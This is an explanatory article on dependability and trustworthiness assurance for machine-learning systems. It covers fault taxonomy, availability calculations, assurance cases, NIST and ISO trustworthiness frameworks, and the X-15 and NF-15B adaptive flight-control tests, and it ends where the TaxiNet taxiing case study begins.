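# Dependability and Trustworthiness Assurance for Learning-Based Systems over Their Lifecycle

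## What dependability means, and what changes when a system learns

In computer engineering, dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Engineers developed the idea for telephone exchanges, aircraft computers and other machines whose every function somebody had designed and written down. They now have to apply it to learning-based systems, such as a network trained on photographs to recognise road signs or a program trained on text to answer questions. The behaviour of these systems comes from data, so nobody writes the rules they follow, and retraining can change those rules.

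The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which drew on work that a joint committee of two professional bodies began in 1980. According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), each community of specialists used words such as fault and failure in its own way until Jean-Claude Laprie proposed a model for the whole field in the early 1990s.

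Avizienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The first is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. This requires a justification, so a machine that has run for a year without trouble, for reasons nobody understands, does not yet qualify. The second is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which applies to systems that sometimes fail, as all systems do. A learned model needs both definitions. It will make mistakes, so somebody has to decide how many are tolerable, and there has to be a reason to expect a good record to continue. They define trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance may be unthinking, or unwilling where a user has no alternative, so people can trust a system far more than the evidence warrants.

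### Five attributes, and a formula for one of them

Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is the continuity of that service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo modification and repair. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. The attributes can conflict. For example, halting a train whenever two sensors disagree improves safety but causes delays.

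Availability is the easiest to put into numbers. If MTTF is the mean time to failure, counted from the moment the system last came back into service, and MTTR is the mean time to repair, then the long-run share of time in which the system is ready is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A system that runs for 999 hours on average before it fails, and then needs 1 hour of repair, has an availability of 999/1,000, or 99.9%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the remaining 0.1% is 8.76 hours of downtime.

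A machine that fails every 9.99 hours on average and recovers in 36 seconds is also available 99.9% of the time. It too is down for 8.76 hours a year, but in 876 short breaks instead of about nine long ones. If failures arrive at a constant rate (the usual simplification), the probability of running for 24 hours without one is e^(−24/MTTF). That gives about 98% for the machine with hour-long repairs and 9% for the machine with 36-second repairs. Short breaks could be acceptable for a web shop but not for an aircraft's flight computer, so engineers state reliability separately, as the probability of correct service over a given period under given conditions.

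Such targets can be wrong. The AAS, a system meant to replace ageing air traffic control computers in the United States, was originally limited to 3 seconds of complete outage a year, or roughly 99.99999% availability. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. Avizienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably high requirement as a specification fault because it drives up cost and can make a project fail. The original AAS failed in development, at a loss of $1.5 billion.

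With a learned model, it is hard to decide when a failure has occurred. Server logs record when a machine stops answering. A sign classifier that answers every request promptly but gets one in fifty wrong looks almost perfectly available in the logs, even though any period of incorrect service is an outage under the definitions above. Most wrong classifications are unsignalled failures in the taxonomy, meaning that they occur without a warning.

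Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises a deeper objection to the formula. Measures such as MTTF were developed for hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers know the rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and remain until someone changes it. Khlaaf concludes that hardware techniques are unsuitable for machine learning, where failures are usually systematic. This seems right about failure rates per hour, but probability is still relevant because chance can enter through the inputs. A frozen classifier may give the same answer to the same photograph every time, but nobody knows which photographs it will receive. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accordingly defines the failure rate per input, as the share of inputs meeting the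 stated assumptions for which the system breaks its guarantees.

### From a fault to a failure

Most of the theory builds on three concepts: failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or condition activates it, and many errors never reach the user because later processing overwrites them or a safeguard catches them. A component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it, where it can cause further errors and failures.

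Engineers do not all use these words in the same way. Khlaaf follows an international software vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error may be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so error comes before fault. Dependability research still commonly uses the order fault, error, failure. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) applies that order to programs that run on a blockchain.

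A car that recognises road signs with a trained classifier can show how the chain works in a learned model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) gives the example of a data set that holds only German road signs, which would be irrelevant to a system for British roads. A German give-way sign is a blank inverted triangle with a red border, while the British one has the words GIVE WAY inside it. Suppose the developers of a car intended for Britain trained its classifier on German photographs and nobody noticed.

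The fault is the gap in the training data, together with the weakness it leaves in the learned parameters. It does no harm during trials in Munich. At a junction near Leeds, a camera image of a lettered triangle activates it, and the classifier gives its highest score to "advertising board". The error is the resulting absence of a give-way line from the car's internal picture of the road. This error need not cause a failure if a stored map marks the junction or a plausibility check flags a triangular advertisement at a crossroads. Otherwise, the planning software maintains the car's speed and the car enters the junction without yielding, which is a service failure.

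Burton describes the same sequence in slightly different terms. Limits in the data or the model's architecture cause insufficiencies in the model, certain inputs (triggering conditions) uncover them, and a safety-related failure follows when later processing does not compensate enough for the wrong output. The definition leaves open whether to call the missing photographs, the parameters, or the decision to buy a German data set the fault. In practice, engineers tend to apply the label to something they can change, which here is the data.

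In their 2004 taxonomy, Avizienis and colleagues also measure failure against what the system is for, not only against its written specification. A service can comply with the specification and still be unacceptable because the specification was at fault, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. They grant that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". This view of failure is useful for learning systems, where it can be hard to say, for example, whether a chatbot's answer was wrong or only unhelpful.

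### Four means, old and new

Engineers have four classical means of making a system dependable: preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them, and forecasting them. None is complete, so projects combine them.

Programmers prevent faults with modular designs, strongly typed languages and coding rules. For a learned model, most of the preventive work is on the data. Developers have to collect samples that match the intended use, label them correctly, and protect them from tampering. Ashmore and colleagues warn that malicious samples can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs that an attacker chooses. Finding backdoors was still an open problem when they wrote.

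Tolerance means that the system continues to deliver correct service despite a fault. The usual methods are to detect the error and recover, or to run several channels and compare their outputs. Identical channels protect against wear and radiation, because physical parts fail more or less independently, but repeatable design faults require channels with separate designs. Two copies of the German-trained classifier return the same wrong answer, and two different networks trained on the same photographs may well do so too. In the taxonomy, these are common-mode failures. Designers therefore use components of another kind, such as a runtime monitor that suppresses the model's output when an input looks unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution input), or a simple rule that checks whether the output is physically plausible. The coverage of such components, which is the probability that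 they work given that the error has occurred, must also be measured.

Fault removal has three steps in conventional development: verification shows that something is wrong, diagnosis locates the fault, and correction removes it. Engineers then verify the system again to check that the correction broke nothing else. Developers can find inputs on which a learned model fails fairly easily. Diagnosis is the hard step because a wrong answer may come from missing data, bad labels, an unsuitable architecture or a training run that stopped at the wrong time. Correction usually means adding data and training again.

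Forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will become active and what the consequences will be. Hardware engineers compute this from the failure rates of parts, while software testers estimate it by running the software on inputs that resemble real use. The software method also applies to learned models, but forecasters must also watch for drift, a change in the data or the setting that makes earlier results a poor guide. They also need more precise estimates to claim that failures are rarer, and for very rare failures the amount of testing required soon becomes impractical.

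### Where the classical assumptions weaken

All four means lean on assumptions that conventional software met tolerably well. The largest is that somebody can write down what the system should do. Burton regards a complete specification of correct outputs as infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning; training data stand in for it. What engineers can still write is a contract, which in symbols reads

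for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever an input i satisfies the assumptions A about the surroundings, the system's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. Nobody can prove this for every possible street scene, so developers infer it from samples and accept the system if the guarantees hold with at least an agreed probability.

To turn "detect a pedestrian in the road" into a guarantee, the developers have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person a parked van can hide, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. They may also want a guarantee about the model's confidence scores, for instance that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Even then, the people who label the images settle part of the specification, probably without knowing it. Ashmore and colleagues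 give the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, whom a labeller could call a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Learning also weakens the link from requirement to code. In certified software, engineers trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise them, so a reviewer can look for requirements without code and for code without a requirement. A network with ten million parameters has no line that implements the requirement for the lettered give-way sign. Engineers have to trace the requirement to part of the training data instead, and from there to results on similar pictures. This trace is useful but provides less evidence. It shows that the developers provided for the requirement and that the model did well on the samples, but not what inside the model produces the result.

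A third change is that repairs are no longer local. A programmer who corrects one faulty line can usually argue that distant parts of the program behave as before. Retraining doesn't support that argument, because it can change every parameter. Suppose a classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test images and its retrained successor makes 150. The successor may have fixed 50 mistakes and added none, or fixed 120 and added 70. Accuracy rises from 98% to 98.5% in both cases, but in the second, users who depended on the old model for those 70 images are worse off.

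Finally, a dependability specification describes the environment in which the system will work, and tests are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble that environment. For example, a frozen model might fail on 0.1% of daytime images and 1% of night-time images. If a tenth of its images are taken at night, it fails on 0.19% overall. In a fleet that does 40% of its driving at night, the figure rises to 0.46%, although the model's parameters have not changed. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, make the general point that accuracy on a test set invites overconfidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will be like past data. Burton adds that in an environment as open as road traffic, nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs, so every measured failure rate is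 an approximation.

Online learning changes a model's parameters while it is in service. The 2004 taxonomy divides a system's life into development and use, and treats any modification during use as maintenance, which it counts as a development process. By that definition, a system that learns in service never leaves development. Each change can introduce a fault, and it reaches users without an acceptance test unless the designers build one in.

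Older software also lacked complete specifications and predictable operating environments. Avizienis and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that specifications are likely to contain faults, that checking assumptions against reality is generally not achievable, and that there was no accepted basis for calculating probabilities for some attributes, such as safety with respect to accidental design faults. Assessors had responded by examining the development process as well as the product. Machine learning has made all of these problems worse, and assessors can respond in the same way now.

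### The machine-learning lifecycle

Examining how developers work requires knowing the stages of that work. Ashmore and colleagues divide the lifecycle of a machine-learning component into four: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Developers repeat these stages, and a poor result at one sends them back to an earlier one.

Data management produces separate collections for training and verification, and an independent team can hold the verification data. The developers gather samples, convert them to a common format, label them, and create artificial samples where real ones would be too dangerous or costly to collect. For assurance, the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The German signs fail on relevance. A set of animal pictures in which each species always appears against the same background is incomplete, since a model could learn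 the background instead of the animal. Completeness is harder to achieve than the other properties because the data must cover ordinary inputs, such as a camera image with a fly on the lens, inputs caused by a breakdown elsewhere, such as a cracked lens, and inputs constructed by an attacker. Data from volunteers who are mostly between 20 and 40 are unbalanced for a product meant for all ages. Accuracy concerns both sensors and labels.

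In model learning, developers choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. They then run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. They also set hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training process, and may start from a model that someone else trained for a related task. A reused model is still affected by its earlier training, including any gaps in training data that the new developers have never seen.

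Verification then checks how the trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Most of the evidence comes from tests on the separate data set. For some properties, engineers can use formal verification, which shows by mathematical proof or exhaustive search that the property holds. The verification data need to stay independent, because if developers adjust the model in response to the results and then test it on the same data again, they are in effect using those data for training.

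Deployment combines the verified model with conventional software in a complete system. It also includes monitoring and updating, either online or offline with a new release. Data from operation can feed back into the first stage. Organisations often divide this work. Ellis and colleagues sort assurance techniques by whether they serve development, acquisition or sustainment. They also distinguish white-box techniques, which need access to the model or source code, from black-box techniques, which need only inputs and outputs. A buyer without access to the model or source code can use only black-box techniques and must rely on the supplier's statements or documents for any other assurance.

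### The assurance case

All this yields test reports, data audits, proofs and monitoring logs, which do not justify a claim about the system on their own. Engineers connect them in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is acceptable safety, the document is called a safety case. An assurance case has four parts. The claim is the statement that someone wants others to accept. The context specifies the version of the system, the operating conditions and the meaning of the terms. The evidence consists of observations and results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim in this context, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones.

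A small invented case for the sign-recognising car, after its makers have replaced the German data, might look like this.

| Ingredient | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car fails to register a give-way sign on fewer than 1 in 5,000 approaches. |
| Context | Frozen model, version 3.2; British roads, daylight, dry weather, speeds up to 40 mph. |
| Argument | The classifier misses few signs. The stored map supplies most of the ones it misses. Both therefore miss the same sign very rarely. |
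| Evidence | 6 misses in 4,000 recorded approaches; a survey in which the map contained 90% of give-way junctions. |

The classifier misses 0.15% of signs and the map lacks 10% of junctions, so multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. This calculation is valid only if the two kinds of miss are independent. All six signs the classifier missed may have been of a new style, at newly built junctions that the map also lacked. The true rate would then be nearer 1 in 670, and the claim would be false even though every piece of evidence was correct. Setting the case out in this form lets a reviewer find the weak step and ask for the missing check, here a comparison of the six approaches with the map. The makers could also narrow the context to junctions that the map contains. Either way, the survey will become outdated as councils build roads, so somebody has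 to keep updating the case.

The top claim is easy to get wrong, and Khlaaf accuses the AI field of regularly doing so. Developers present evidence that a system does what they intended as evidence that it is safe. Safety concerns harm to others, which can result even when a system works exactly as intended. Khlaaf contrasts two requirements for an automated car. The first is that it should take the appropriate lane for its next turn. The second is that it should not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement on every trip and still cause crashes.

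Burton considers the failure rate from tests typically insufficient as evidence on its own, because the system's surroundings are complex. He would add targeted studies of the model's known insufficiencies and measurements of how well safeguards catch the remaining errors during operation. He also expects that for many applications, no convincing safety case will be possible until developers narrow the operating conditions or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

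### From dependability to trustworthiness

In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues compared trustworthiness with dependability and found the two essentially equivalent in their goals and in the threats they address. Trustworthiness has since taken on a broader meaning. For example, a program that sorts job applications may be available, reliable and secure, and still discriminate against older applicants. One could force this into the classical scheme as a fault in the specification, but nothing in the scheme would lead anyone to look for it.

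The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). NIST developed the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and is now revising it. A system should be valid and reliable, which together count as one characteristic and form the base for the others. It should be safe, and it should be secure and resilient (able to recover from unexpected trouble). It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. People should be able to find out how it reaches its outputs (explainability) and what those outputs mean (interpretability). Those responsible for the system should be open about it (transparency) and answer for it (accountability), and these two qualities, which form one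 characteristic, relate to all the others.

Of the five classical attributes, the list keeps reliability and safety as separate headings and places availability and integrity under security. It has no heading for maintainability, which is odd because developers retrain these systems every few months. It adds fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability.

NIST takes several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary that describes trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Stakeholders include more people than users. The rejected job applicant, for example, never used the sorting program but has a stake in it. The vocabulary's definition of reliability stays close to the classical one: performance as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Its definition of robustness is broader than that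 of the 2004 taxonomy, where the term meant dependability in the face of external faults. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, and NIST extends it to unanticipated uses. A claim that a model is robust is therefore hard to assess without knowing which sense is meant and what range of conditions it covers.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), the quality model for AI systems, reaches a similar result in a different way, by extending the general quality model for software. It adds properties that matter for AI, including adaptability, transparency, robustness, user control and an operator's ability to intervene. For systems in use, it also adds the mitigation of societal and ethical risks, so ethics can be a project requirement in its own right, with its own supporting evidence.

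Evidence is harder to get for the added qualities than for the old ones. Availability can be calculated with a formula, but people disagree about what fairness is across cultures and applications, and a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. The qualities also conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST offers no rule for resolving such conflicts. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement in each setting, and asks the people who choose to do so openly and be able to justify the result. A transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an opaque one is.

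## Flight controllers that learned in the air

Engineers had to assess machines that change themselves in service long before neural networks were common. From December 1961, NASA flew an X-15 rocket plane whose control system adjusted its own settings throughout each flight. On its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, the plane broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) called it the only accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

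### How the X-15 set its own gains

A flight controller steadies an aircraft by moving the control surfaces against any unwanted rotation. Its gain is how far it moves them for a given rate of rotation. In thin air the surfaces have little to push against, so the gain has to be high. Lower down, where the air is denser, the same gain would make the controller overcorrect and the aircraft oscillate. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that searched for the right gain automatically.

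Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the search. The controller raised the gain until the loop of electronics and actuators began to tremble, on the verge of instability, and tried to hold it there. A filter picked out the frequency of this trembling, and a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

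y = |G_f δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G_f is the filter and k is the amount of trembling allowed. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it.

The method worked without accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots rated the adaptive X-15 about the same as the other two in most phases of flight. They preferred it in thin air, and especially during re-entry, when it damped oscillations before the deceleration built up.

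However, trembling at one frequency is only an indirect sign of approaching instability. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements contain the same frequency, and they lowered the gain when nothing was wrong. Large, slow signals pushed the electronics to their limits and hid the trembling, so the gain rose too far. The control surfaces then could not move fast enough to follow their commands, and the aircraft could enter a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. The 1971 report describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control had used up all their movement.

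### The last flight

About a minute after launch on the last flight, at roughly 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The experiment had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes (NASA, 2015).

The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But near the top of its climb, the aircraft steered with small rockets. To save fuel, the designers had set these to switch on when the average gain reached the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%. The noise therefore disabled the rockets for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indication that they were off.

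He switched to a manual rocket control. According to Thompson and Welsh, he then apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft further from its heading, until it was flying sideways at 240,000 feet and went into a spin. About 35 seconds before he reported the spin, ground control had told him that he was in "real good shape".

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, with its gains at maximum. The gains should have fallen as the air thickened, but they didn't because large commands again hid the trembling. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll, and the aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet.

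Thompson and Welsh blamed other design choices as well as adaptation. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this oscillation. But they added that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have coped with such compromises in the design. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, also identify earlier failures. Managers had not required environmental tests for equipment they did not consider critical to flight, and ground control did not warn Adams although its data had become erratic. They attribute the break-up to the controller's oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented the break-up if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control.

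Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, and obtained a drift in heading, a spinning dive and a limit cycle much like the real ones. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same failure. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with today's methods, which is more than the simulation can support. In NASA's account, the noise switched off the rockets rather than weakening a surface, and the actions of a pilot without good information then led to the loss of control. The simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, although the real one did.

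NASA drew a more modest lesson from the accident, about methods of analysis. Describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century, predicts when a control system of this kind will oscillate. Jeb Orr, an engineer who reviewed the accident, thought designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the case.

### A neural network on an F-15

The X-15 controller adjusted one gain for each axis of rotation. In early 2006, NASA began flight tests of a controller that had to learn more than that, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The system was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without having to identify what had broken.

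Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the control loop in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. The pilot's stick movement enters a reference model, a formula for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. Dynamic inversion then uses a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate the control-surface movements that would produce that response. A conventional compensator corrects the difference between the reference and the measured motion. If the difference is too large for this compensator, the neural network adds a further correction.

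There were three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and they were tiny by present standards. Each multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results; the one for pitch had seven weights. The software updated each weight 80 times a second by the rule

dW/dt = −G (Z B + L |Z| W)

Here W is the weight, B its input, Z the error signal and G the speed of learning. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second pulls it back towards zero, more strongly as the weight grows. The two terms cancel when the size of W reaches B/L, so a weight that starts small cannot exceed the largest value of B/L.

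NASA tested the system with two artificial failures. In one, engineers applied a multiplier to the response of the canards (small wings ahead of the main wing) to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. A multiplier of 1 was normal, and at −1.75 the aircraft was barely stable without adaptation. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports two measured safety margins. The gain margin is how far the loop's gain can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, the loop can tolerate.

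| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, with network | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |

At −1.50, an 18% drop in gain would have made the unassisted aircraft unstable. With the network it could lose 44%.

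These are good results, but Bosworth calculated the margins with the weights fixed at their average over the test manoeuvre, and in flight the weights kept changing. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.50, the weights changed again and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely than before, but its margin against too much gain had shrunk. Bosworth warned that further growth could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The network had no measurement of the margin, so its learning did not take the reduction into account.

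### What the pilots reported

The other failure froze the left half of the horizontal tail, so a pitch command produced half the expected pitching and a good deal of roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

Both pilots gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for fine tracking. With the tail frozen and no adaptation by the network, Pilot A gave a 5 on the first attempt and a 3 when repeating the test on a later day. The pilot had adapted, which left the network less to improve. Pilot B gave ratings of 4, 3 and 3 for three positions of the frozen surface.

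Adaptation did not consistently improve handling. Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish, and measured unwanted roll was about 30% lower on that flight. Pilot B rated pitch control 4 each time but roll control 7, 7 and 4, where higher is worse. In the two cases rated 7, the aircraft had a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it.

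Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch correction. Another weight, in the roll network, could have offset it but hardly changed. The designers had given the learning rule dead zones, ranges of error that it ignored, to keep it from responding to noise. They set these at 120% of the errors seen when a healthy aircraft manoeuvred fairly hard in simulation. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the pilot was fighting the oscillation.

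Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper flaw. The pitch and roll networks each took the conventional compensator's output as an input, and that output came from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction and acted like an ever higher gain. After studying recorded weights on the ground, engineers redesigned the controller to drop that input, use a single dead zone per axis and learn more slowly. In flight with a frozen tail surface, the new controller performed significantly better than the old network or no adaptation.

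### Protections and their side effects

The network ran on a single research processor with no backup. The flight-critical computers, which had four redundant channels, held the limits and safety monitors and could disengage the network, returning the aircraft to conventional control. Engineers call this combination of a complex controller, a simpler trusted one and a switch between them the Simplex architecture. In a summary of the programme, Bosworth reported that only very aggressive pilot inputs had triggered a safety disengagement. The monitors apparently did not disengage the network during the roll oscillation.

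Limits on the weights restricted the network's authority, which limited the harm it could do if it learned something wrong, but they also restricted useful learning. In the frozen-tail tests, one pitch weight was usually at its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have improved pitch tracking.

A confidence measure on the network's output can add a further check. The output is a weighted sum of the terms in B, so its variance is BᵀΣB, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights (how uncertain each weight is and how their errors are correlated). A monitor can ignore the network whenever this variance exceeds a threshold. This would help with unfamiliar combinations of inputs, but it would help less when a weight has settled on a harmful value with little apparent uncertainty.

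A switch to a backup must also happen for the right reason and while the backup can still recover the aircraft. The X-15 had a circuit that cut out the yaw damper if a sensor appeared to have failed. During Adams's spin, the yaw rate exceeded 20 degrees per second, and the circuit treated a correct reading as a sign of a broken gyroscope.

### What a stability proof guarantees

Control theorists responded to the early failures by looking for adaptive controllers they could prove stable. Most of the proofs use a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which is to find a quantity that behaves like stored energy and show that it can't grow.

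One weight is enough to show the idea. Let e be the tracking error, and let w be the gap between the current weight and an ideal weight that would cancel the damage exactly. Suppose that

de/dt = −a e + w B, and dw/dt = −G e B

with a and G positive. The error dies away by itself except where the wrong weight feeds it, and the weight moves against the error. Now take V = e²/2 + w²/(2G). Its rate of change is

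dV/dt = −a e² + e w B − e w B = −a e²

which is never positive. Neither e nor w can therefore grow without limit, and if the inputs are bounded too, the error shrinks to zero. Nothing forces w to zero, because learning stops once the error has gone, wherever the weight happens to be. Even in this ideal case the controller need not find the correct weight.

For the F-15, Burken and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee, that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Pilot B's oscillation was also bounded, so a bound is useful to an assessor only if somebody calculates it and shows that the aircraft is safe anywhere inside it.

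The one-weight proof also assumes that an ideal weight exists and stays constant, that corrections act at once, and that the surfaces can carry out every command. On the F-15, the link between the network and the flight computer added a delay of four or five steps (50 to 62.5 milliseconds). On the X-15, the surfaces reached their top speed. Dydek and colleagues relax the assumption about surfaces by estimating how much of the error comes from a surface reaching the end of its travel, and learning only from the rest. Their method doesn't cover the limit on how fast a surface can move, which is the limit the X-15 reached. The equations also treat the pilot's stick movement as an external signal, but in a pilot-induced oscillation it depends on what the aircraft has just done.

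### Present aviation rules

European rules for machine learning in aircraft are still being developed. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the consultation period as three months. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), as Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt this general framework to each branch of aviation.

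The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are writing a companion standard with guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The joint committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also listed a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), with a target of June 2027.

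Both efforts start from frozen models. EASA's concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning, the guidance that preceded the proposal, covers offline learning, in which developers finish training before they seek approval. Drafts of the joint standard also covered offline learning. The announced scope of NPA 2025-07 is supervised and unsupervised learning. Those terms describe the data a model learns from, not when it learns, but an applicant would be wise to assume a frozen model there too.

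An approval applies to a particular design, and so does the evidence behind it. At 80 updates a second, the F-15 network could pass through 288,000 sets of weights in an hour, none of which anyone had tested individually. Two aircraft of the same type would come to handle differently, so pilots could not rely on what they had learned in one when they flew the other. After the X-15, Thompson and Welsh made the simpler argument that a designer should first show that adaptation is worth its complexity, because fixed-gain controllers had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6.

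However, a frozen controller can meet conditions that nobody designed it for. Bosworth cites an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system to handle. Freezing the controller prevents it from learning something harmful in flight, but does not change the likelihood of an accident like this one.

NASA continued to use adaptation in its Space Launch System rocket, whose fixed-gain controller has a small adaptive part that raises the gain when tracking is poor and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The designers kept the algorithm simple enough to relate to classical stability margins. In 2013, an F/A-18 fighter flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test it. The algorithm adjusts so few numbers that engineers can analyse their whole permitted range. Engineers must also check how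 fast the settings may change, since a system that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting changes quickly.

Requiring every model to be frozen therefore seems too strict for a system that adapts only a few bounded gains, but reasonable for a large network, whose possible states nobody can fully examine. The practical alternative for large networks is to train them on the ground with flight data and release a new frozen version, perhaps under a plan that the regulator has approved in advance. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a method for assuring safety throughout the life of such a system.

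## An aircraft-taxiing network with a runtime monitor

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Its neural network is trained before use and then frozen, so it cannot learn harmful settings during operation the way the F-15's networks did. It still has to work in light and weather that its training images may not have covered. Boeing built it for Assured Autonomy, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded ways to show that machines with learned components are safe. Several teams in the programme studied the taxiing problem, and researchers still use it as a test case.

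A camera on the right wing faces forward. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering command.

### Searching for failures

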